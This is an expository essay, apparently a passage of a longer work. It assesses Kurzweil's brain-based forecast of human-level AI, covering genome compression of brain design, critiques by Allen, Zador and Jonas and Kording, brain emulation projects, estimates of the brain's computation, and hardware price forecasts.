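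Each of them is partly right. How long a description must be depends on the machinery that reads it. A few million bytes of DNA are enough for a fertilized egg because the egg already has that machinery, but a programmer would have to write it or find a substitute. Kurzweil's figure therefore limits only how much information evolution had to store, and an engineer's program could be longer. But an engineer who wants only the brain's methods can skip embryonic development, much as someone can copy a chip's logic without copying the factory.

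A short design can take a very long time to find, a weakness that neither man dwells on. Someone who has only a picture of the Mandelbrot set must somehow guess the formula, even though anyone who has the formula can draw the picture. In the brain, for example, anatomists worked out the regular wiring of the cerebellum in the 1960s, but neuroscientists still disagree about what the cerebellum computes.

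### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves gave reasons to expect a long search. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, addressed Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
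2. People can get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045. They have barely begun, and major discoveries, such as cortical columns, come at irregular intervals rather than ever faster.
4. Engineers are unlikely to duplicate a brain by then. Even with a good scan, they would need to know how the parts behave.
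5. AI researchers are unlikely to create an equivalent from scratch by then, because they are far from the goal and their progress is not reliably exponential.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

They support the premises about brain science and AI research with what they call the complexity brake, the idea that each advance in understanding a natural system makes the next one harder. As scientists go deeper, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. For duplication, they use an analogy quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how everything works together.

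*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of Kurzweil's reply to Allen. Kurzweil took Allen to claim that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He called this impossible because such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, and the compressed genome holds only tens of millions. He concluded that the design must be highly redundant, with about a billion pattern recognizers in the cortex (he lowered this to 300 million the next year) and massive repetition even in the connections among them.

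If he is right, redundancy weakens the brake considerably, because scientists who understood one recognizer would also understand the others. But the brake also applies within a single recognizer. Its neurons have elaborate branches and its synapses contain hundreds of proteins, so understanding the first one could take a long time, and repetition would not make that work easier.

Other critics of Allen defended duplication. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that people can model systems they do not understand, so a sufficiently detailed scan would yield a thinking machine even if nobody could explain it. He expects scanners to record the brain's function as well as its structure, and mentions functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). But fMRI tracks blood flow, and each point in the image covers a great many neurons. It cannot show what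 a single synapse does, which is the kind of knowledge Allen and Greaves said was missing.

AI Impacts finds that Allen and Greaves offer too little evidence about rates of progress to settle the matter. Myers made the same complaint about Kurzweil, who predicted exponential growth in knowledge of the brain without measuring how much scientists knew already or how much they needed to know.

### Design and stored content

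Kurzweil and his critics often mean different things by the brain's complexity. In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil distinguishes the brain's design from the state of one mature brain, which he thinks would take thousands of trillions of bytes to describe. He calls the design a billion times simpler. His own figures give a smaller but still enormous ratio of 10 to 20 million, based on a thousand trillion bytes for the mature brain and 50 to 100 million for the design.

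Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates how much information it takes to list the brain's connections. Recording where a synapse leads requires picking out one neuron from about 10^11, which takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. The brain has about 10^14 connections, so the full list takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the whole uncompressed genome can hold.

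Other estimates depend on what one records. *Lost in translation* cites a minimal figure based on one bit per synapse, while *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) assumes that each neuron's neighbors are stored as 64-bit numbers.

| What the description covers | Bits |
|---|---|
| The brain's share of the compressed genome (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10^8 |
| The whole genome, uncompressed | 6 × 10^9 |
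| One bit for each synapse (*Lost in translation*) | 10^14 |
| The target of each synapse (Zador) | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| The neighbors of each neuron, as 64-bit numbers (*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*) | 1.3 × 10^16 |

A small enough animal's genome can list every connection between its neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) considers the worm C. elegans, which has 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection among them has 302², or about 90,000, entries, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, more than enough for the table. The human genome is only about ten times as large, too small to list the human brain's connections, so it can hold only rules for wiring them.

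Uniformity makes those rules shorter, but it barely shortens the list of one person's connections. Suppose each of 100 cortical areas needed its own circuit, and each circuit took 25 million bytes to describe. The total would be 2.5 billion bytes, three times the size of the whole genome, so this example exaggerates how much uniformity could save. If all 100 areas shared one circuit, the description of the circuits would shrink by 99%. But Zador's list of connections comes to about 460 trillion bytes, so the description of that person's brain would shrink by only about 0.0005%.

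A good wiring rule could also shorten the list by narrowing each neuron's possible partners. If the rule left only 1,000 candidates for each connection, recording the right one would take 10 bits instead of 37. The brain's 10^14 connections would still take 10^15 bits, more than 160,000 times the capacity of the genome. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, as some estimates suggest, the total would be ten times larger. Recording the strength of each synapse would add more.

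Not all of the brain's wiring stores knowledge or memory. Kurzweil notes that the wiring plan includes a great deal of randomness, and someone building a new brain could presumably replace one set of random connections with another. But someone copying a particular person would first have to know which connections are random and which hold something the person learned, and nobody can yet tell these apart reliably.

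Shuvaev and colleagues tested how well a short set of rules can specify a network's connections. They trained an artificial network with about 600,000 adjustable connection strengths to recognize handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. A second network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, served as its genome. This smaller network took the labels of any two units in the large one and calculated how strongly to connect them. They trained the two together, repeatedly fitting the small network to the large one and then rebuilding the large one from it.

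The large network, built entirely from the small network's rules, recognized 94% of new digits before any further training. The rules were 322 times smaller than the list of connections they produced. Accuracy was still 79% with more than 1,000-fold compression. When the group shuffled the generated connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, so the arrangement of the connections mattered. The rules for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognize clothing. But in a larger network trained on color photographs, rules for the earliest layers did help with a different task, reading house numbers.

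This experiment supports Kurzweil's argument because a short description can produce a large network that works. But the small network only approximates the original connection strengths, so it preserves the skill while losing much of the detail. That loss is acceptable for reverse engineering but not for copying a particular person. The compression was also only about 300-fold, whereas the brain's wiring contains several hundred thousand times as much information as the human genome.

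Zador also questions whether the short part of the description is mainly a learning rule. Many animals can do complicated things almost from birth. Colts, for example, can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome must therefore contain wiring rules for many particular abilities. Zador thinks a canonical circuit may well exist alongside these rules, with minor variations from area to area. If so, engineers who worked out that circuit would still have to discover the innate wiring.

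Reverse engineers can supply the missing content by training their machine, and Kurzweil has always said that an artificial neocortex would need an education. Emulators don't have that option. As Myers put it, nobody could emulate Kurzweil's own brain by making his cortex a uniform array of identical modules.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Even if the design is short enough for people to understand, they still need methods that can find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried common neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and traced all its wiring, which allowed an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three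 games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

The researchers disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage to learn what different regions do. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. Those transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, that one game needed and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specialized for Donkey Kong.

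Other methods produced equally plausible results. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, like neurons that respond most to a certain stimulus, although they didn't directly set the brightness. Activity averaged over parts of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into types, though the chip has only one physical type. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which are real features. None of these methods showed what engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

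The chip's basic parts are about as uniform as they could be, but that did not make the chip easy to understand. Its function depends on how identical transistors form adders and registers, and how those work together. Kurzweil could answer that a cortical module is more like an adder than a transistor, so understanding one would explain much more than understanding a transistor does. But researchers would first have to recognize the module, and the methods in this test failed to find the adders.

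The test was harsh in some ways. Because the simulation was slow, Jonas and Kording recorded only the games starting up, and they concede that tasks isolating a single operation could have made the damage experiments more informative. They also warn against generalizing too freely from processors to brains. Still, the chip is far smaller than a brain and behaves predictably, and they could access every signal in it, so most of the differences should have made their work easier.

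Their results also partly support Cannon. The analysis methods could not explain how the circuit worked, but the wiring map still made an exact simulation possible because engineers know precisely how a transistor responds to its inputs. Nobody has comparable knowledge of every neuron and synapse, so a brain's wiring map would not be enough.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

One reader answered Myers in 2010 by citing the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had said the whole human brain could be simulated within ten years. Markram led Switzerland's Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). It started in 2013 with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade and had cost about €600 million when it ended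 in 2023.

In July 2014, neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project. The letter eventually gathered hundreds of signatures. It objected to the project's management and narrow approach, after its leaders had dropped much of the cognition research from the core plan. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics the following year, and the project changed its leadership and put more emphasis on shared tools and data.

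Neither project simulated a whole human or rodent brain. Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's total and one twenty-thousandth of a person's. Researchers had imaged only about a cubic millimeter of rodent brain in enough detail to see its wiring, so the modelers had to assume many of the connections. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

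*Reconstructing a brain* (2015) quotes a team that had mapped a tiny volume of cortex and found that overlap between neurons' branches does not easily explain which neurons connect. The team called such overlap a central premise of the Human Brain Project. If overlap were enough to predict connections, modelers could place typical cells in typical positions and fill in the synapses by rule. The team also thought its work challenged the idea that neuroscientists need only more data to understand the brain.

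These projects did not directly test Kurzweil's plan. He told Allen he was not proposing to simulate an entire brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. The missed forecast is stronger evidence against rapid duplication than against his plan. It also fits what Allen and Greaves said about brain science, since large sums of money and faster computers did not bring understanding on schedule.

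### AI without an understanding of the brain

Allen and Greaves also wrote that people could not create the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. AI developers have since made substantial progress without that understanding by training large language models to predict text, starting from random connection strengths. As of late 2026, these models write working software and prove new mathematical theorems. A year earlier, Schons wrote that they surpassed people at many cognitive tasks.

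The 2011 discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* reports that Allen doubted AI could infer, for example, that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. A commenter there replied that strong AI would probably not be far off by the time an AI could do so. Language models now make such inferences routinely.

Allen and Greaves listed building an equivalent from scratch as one possible way to get the software, but they badly underestimated that approach. Their claim that understanding must come first has proved wrong for a wide range of intellectual work. They may still be right that neuroscience advances slowly and irregularly, because progress in AI did not depend on neuroscience.

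Zador made a similar mistake from the opposite direction. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Language models have disproved this for language and much of reasoning. His argument may hold up better for animals' physical skills, such as stalking prey, which depend on bodies and innate wiring that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

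The same progress makes Kurzweil's date for human-level AI look much better than his critics expected, but it gives little support to his claim about the cortex. The structure of the visual cortex did inspire convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an entire image, and Kurzweil reports that studies of the early stages of auditory processing improved speech recognition. But Zador attributes most of the progress to faster computers, larger data sets and networks that need less hand design. Kurzweil conceded in his reply to Allen that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions.

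Language models also illustrate the difference between design and stored content. A few thousand lines of code can define a model and its training procedure, while the trained model may contain hundreds of billions of connection strengths. Two models trained with the same code on different data will store different information, and nobody can work out what either has stored from the code alone. Even a complete record of the connection strengths does not explain how a model works. Jonas and Kording called the more complex artificial networks of 2017 completely opaque. Researchers have learned a lot since then but still cannot fully explain any large model.

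This progress changes much less for emulation because, as Schons notes, language models are simulations. Their developers needed to reproduce only a person's abilities, so they could use a vast amount of text in place of that person's experience. Emulating a particular mathematician would still require measurements of that person's synapses, even though a language model can outdo mathematicians without any.

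## How much computation a human brain performs

Kurzweil's forecast assumes that the brain can perform about 10^14 calculations per second. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28, according to AI Impacts (2015). Most researchers now use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, a multiplication or a similar step on a pair of numbers.

Neurons don't do arithmetic the way computers do, so nobody can count the operations in a living brain. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to replace a brain. They disagree partly about how neurons work and partly about whether the computer only has to match what a brain can do or must also reproduce what happens inside it.

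### Scaling up from one piece of tissue

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, the neural tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 10^6 × 10, or 10^9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

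Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. The two numbers agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no measurement of it.

Multiplying by 100,000 assumes that the average cubic millimeter of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic millimeter of retina, though not that the circuits are the same everywhere. This uniformity assumption covers the whole brain, while Mountcastle's hypothesis covers only the neocortex. The result also depends on how one measures size. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain has only about 860 times as many, so scaling by neuron count instead gives roughly 10^12.

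The figure for the retina is uncertain too. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that some recent deep networks that predict the firing of retinal cells require at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. If each of the million output cells needed its own network, the retina would require 10^13 FLOP/s, and scaling up by volume would give 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence, but it shows how high this method's estimates can go.

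Carlsmith lists three of the estimates Kurzweil has made by scaling up from other parts of the brain. Kurzweil estimated 10^14 calculations per second from Lloyd Watts's work on how the brain locates sounds. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. In his 2012 book, Kurzweil estimated that a pattern recognizer takes 3,000 calculations per cycle. At 100 cycles a second, 300 million recognizers would need 9 × 10^13 calculations per second, or about 10^14.

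The 2012 figure is based on the assumption that the neocortex is uniform, and it leaves out the rest of the brain. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, but the cerebellar figure may still be a poor guide to other regions, because nearly all of those neurons have only about four inputs each. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, or about 10,000 per neuron, so a neuron there could take far more computation to model.

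### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives more weight to a method that needs no sample region. It multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) reaching each synapse per second and by the number of operations needed to represent the effect of one spike.

Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10^14 and 10^15. Carlsmith estimates the firing rate mainly from energy limits. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption is chosen to lower the energy used per spike. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings give higher rates, typically 0.5 to 4 per second in the human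 cortex and hippocampus according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition to compute. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations to model this, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 to leave a margin.

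| | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Operations per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| High estimate | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire much faster. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. With one spike per second, his method gives 10^14.

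Carlsmith thinks the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausibly covers learning as well, and that other kinds of signalling, such as neuromodulation, would add comparatively little. He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary. He warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned toward low figures. His calculation has an advantage over Moravec's and Kurzweil's because it would give the same result even if every cortical area had its own circuit.

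AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* starts from nearly the same biology but measures communication. It treats each spike that crosses a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimates that the brain performs 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 steps per second. Computers in a small sample could do about 600 floating-point operations in the time they took to follow one link. At that ratio, the brain's steps correspond to between 10^16 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers balance communication and arithmetic in computers, so it doesn't show how much arithmetic a synapse is equivalent to.

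### Computing inside a single neuron

A model also has to determine when each neuron fires. Neurons are at least a thousand times fewer than synapses, so this cost might seem negligible. But a program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less, whereas it may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second. Carlsmith's totals for 10^11 neurons depend heavily on the neuron model:

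| Model of the neuron | Operations per millisecond | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks currents through the cell membrane | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed model of a pyramidal cell | 10^7 | 10^21 |
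| The detailed model itself (a very rough figure) | 10^10 | 10^24 |

The deep network comes from a 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, which forms the first chapter of *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023). They took a computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell with all its branches, sent random signals to its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model well. One seven-layer network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

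Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let current into the cell only if a chemical signal arrives while the surrounding membrane is already excited. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell, so each branch can act as a small pattern detector. Without these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

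*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. Each is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, which comes to about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Multiplying by all the brain's neurons again assumes uniformity, because it treats a cerebellar granule cell like a large pyramidal cell. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex needed such a network, the total would be about 3 × 10^20.

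Even that may be far too high. Beniaguev and his colleagues regard their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might do the same job. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that accuracy barely improved beyond four layers. But removing three of the later layers would save only about a fifth of the arithmetic, because most of it is in the first layer.

Carlsmith's more basic doubt is that a neuron can be hard to predict without doing much useful computing, just as predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer but a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev's group proposed, as a test, training a living pyramidal neuron to do something a deep network can do, such as classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very skeptical that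 a single neuron could do it.

Dario Amodei, another of the advisers, argued that the shape of a neuron limits how much computation its branches can add. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and deciding whether to fire takes 10 operations, adding up the inputs and deciding takes about 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which makes a similar decision before passing its result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Since branches form a tree, there can't be more such decisions than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

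This argument is weaker against an estimate that counts only spikes. If each of 1,000 inputs fires once per second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes a single addition to process. If the program also has to update 100 branches every millisecond, the computation for the neuron can rise a hundredfold or more. Whether it has to update them depends partly on how much exact spike timing matters. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result in which a network of only two layers could predict a pyramidal cell's output, but that output was measured as an average firing rate. Carlsmith guesses that average rates are sufficient in many parts of the brain, though not all.

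Later work suggests that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models of the large pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, based on tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy or tumors. In the models, a human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven pulses in its branches at once, compared with about 14 for a rat cell. Deep networks of a given depth also fitted the human cell less well than the rat cell.

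Some dendritic branches of human neurons can respond to either of two sets of inputs but not to both together, an operation called XOR that a standard artificial unit cannot perform alone. The larger human cells also seem to perform more computation, at least in these models. The human total could therefore be higher than an estimate based on the layer 5 model, although we can't tell from a poorer fit how much higher.

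### From spikes to molecules

All the models so far deal mainly with electrical activity. If a faithful copy also has to include a cell's chemistry, the requirement rises steeply. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the speed and memory for a human brain at several levels of detail:

| What the model tracks | Number of items | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes |
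|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of small compartments of each neuron | 10^15 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of metabolites in each compartment | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
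| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Locations of those complexes | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The required speed is the number of items times the updates per second times the operations per update. Sandberg and Bostrom put the operations per update at 1 for groups of neurons, 10 for spiking neurons and 1,000 for everything finer. Going from synapses to molecules multiplies the number of items by ten billion and the updates per second by a trillion, because molecules move so fast that the program must recalculate their positions every millionth of a billionth of a second. Memory grows much less, since the computer has to store only the current state, regardless of how often that state is updated.

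Carlsmith noticed that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons doesn't follow from their table, whose entries multiply to 10^19. That is still a hundred times the top of his own range, mostly because their model updates every synapse a thousand times a second, even when no spike has arrived. A program that skips idle synapses could avoid most of that computation.

In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and even their answers covered a ten-millionfold range.

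Eighteen years after that workshop, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. The website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, nevertheless gives working figures of about 10 EFLOP/s (10^19 FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of memory for a human brain. For a mouse brain, it gives 5 to 10 PFLOP/s (up to 10^16 FLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes. The human speed figure is 1,000 to 2,000 times the mouse figure, close to the ratio of neurons in the two brains.

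These figures are for fairly simple models. The group analyzed one scenario with basic spiking neurons and a "moderately complex" one that divides each neuron into five compartments and has synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They caution that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

In a simulation the size of a human brain, memory and the connections between chips are expected to run short before processing power does. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

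Moravec's memory figure was much lower, at 100 terabytes, because he allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. A byte can record a synapse's strength but not which neuron it connects to. Adding Zador's 37 bits per synapse to identify that neuron brings the total to about 560 terabytes, not counting any data about the neurons themselves.

### Matching a brain or copying one

Carlsmith compares his task to looking at an old steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to build another across the same river. The answer may be more than the minimum, since a better design might need fewer bricks. A restorer also couldn't use it to reproduce the steel bridge rivet by rivet.

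A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives, which produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, illustrates the difference. A short program could probably generate the rhythms without modelling any neurons. Even in models that include the neurons, very different synapse strengths can produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model with the right rhythm may have the wrong synapse strengths. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, says that most models also fail to reproduce its smooth changes from one mode of activity to another. Someone who only wanted the basic rhythm might never notice this failure, but an emulation would have to reproduce those changes.

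Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized that copying a brain takes more computation than matching its abilities. Moravec's total comes to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He relied on efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that simulating a particular personality could take up to 10^19 calculations per second, with 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse. That is 100,000 times the 10^14 in his forecast for machines with human abilities.

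Physics limits the computation needed for only one of these goals, matching the brain's abilities. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith thinks a computer is unlikely to need more operations per second than this limit to match the brain's abilities. Sandberg's published figure for the limit is about 2 × 10^22 because he uses a smaller energy per bit.

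Yet Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for metabolites is already more than a thousand times this limit. The two are consistent because only an emulator would have to calculate how the brain's molecules move, and only if the molecules turned out to matter.

These totals exclude the computation needed to prepare the model. Training can take far more computation than a single use. For example, one image-recognition network took about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and 10^19 to train. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general figure for fitting an emulation to brain measurements, because the amount of computation varies too much with the model and the data.

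## Forecasting dates from the falling price of computing

The fourth step in Kurzweil's argument turns an amount of computation into a date. It uses four numbers: the speed R that the machine must reach, the budget B, the speed p that a dollar buys today, and the number of years T in which that speed doubles. The budget buys a speed of B × p today, so it will buy R in T × log₂(R / (B × p)) years. For example, if a dollar buys 10^11 FLOP/s, then $1,000 buys 10^14. Reaching 10^16 on the same budget requires a hundredfold improvement, or 6.6 doublings, which takes about 13 years if each doubling takes two.

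Nothing in this formula represents the software. The result is only the earliest date at which someone could afford the hardware.

### Forecasts that have come due

Moravec set his budget at $1,000 because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer for work that a person could do. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10^14 instructions per second, and concluded in 1998 that a machine that fast would cost $1,000 in the 2020s. He knew that people in the chip industry expected the trend to end soon. Engineers had also expected that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, but progress then sped up.

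According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Moravec had already made one forecast in his 1988 book, where he estimated 10^13 operations per second, assumed a leading supercomputer instead of a cheap machine, and arrived at strong AI by about 2010.

Yudkowsky also cites Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, the requirement he had estimated in 1999, in 2023. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2019 and called this fairly uncontroversial. He found the software problem more interesting and, citing his 2005 book, expected the software by 2029. By 2012 he had cut the requirement to 10^14 calculations per second, and his 2024 book still gives 2029.

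Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combined sales and price estimates for 24 AI chips to calculate how much computing power buyers got per dollar. Most of the chips were graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations, so a dollar bought nearly 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s at that precision.

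| Forecast | Speed | Budget | Due | What the budget bought at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 9 × 10^13 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 | 9 × 10^13 |
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 9 × 10^13 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, slow trend | 10^15 | $1 million | 2023 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, fast trend | 10^18 | $1 million | 2019 | 9 × 10^16 |

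Moravec's 1998 forecast was right about speed. His 1988 hardware forecast was too cautious, since the Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive in 2010. In 2025, six years after Kurzweil's target date of 2019, computing still fell short of his forecast by a factor of more than 100. At the current rate, $1,000 will buy 10^16 FLOP/s in about 2037. The table ignores inflation, but correcting for it would at most double what each budget buys.

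By 2009, Moravec had lost confidence in his price curve. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* reports that he then expected closing the gap to take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts found no evidence of such a slowdown, and the hardware prices it checked in 2015 matched his original curve.

Between 1999 and 2012, Kurzweil cut his estimate of the computing power required for human-level machines 200-fold. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, that much computing would become affordable about 15 years sooner, yet he kept his date of 2029 because it depended on his forecast for software. So the fact that $1,000 now buys roughly 10^14 FLOP/s is weak evidence about whether he was right to choose 2029.

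These comparisons make the hardware look faster and less expensive than it is in practice. Epoch uses the peak speeds that manufacturers list and the price of the chip without the server. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit precision, at which chips are slower, but it also leaves out electricity and cooling. Moravec distinguished general-purpose speed from the speed of a specialized machine. By his figures, Deep Blue was about 3,000 times as fast at processing chess moves as at other tasks. An AI chip likewise reaches its listed speed only on the kind of arithmetic it was built for.

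The budget is also somewhat arbitrary. AI Impacts points out that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, while a person's work may be worth several hundred times that. A company could therefore afford to replace a worker long before the machine's price fell to $1,000. Raising the budget a thousandfold brings the date forward as much as cutting the computing requirement a thousandfold.

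### How far an error moves the date

If the estimate of the computing power needed is wrong by a factor of k, the forecast date moves by T × log₂(k) years, where T is the number of years the price of computing takes to halve. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold error adds only about five years, but estimates of the brain's computation differ by far more than a factor of ten.

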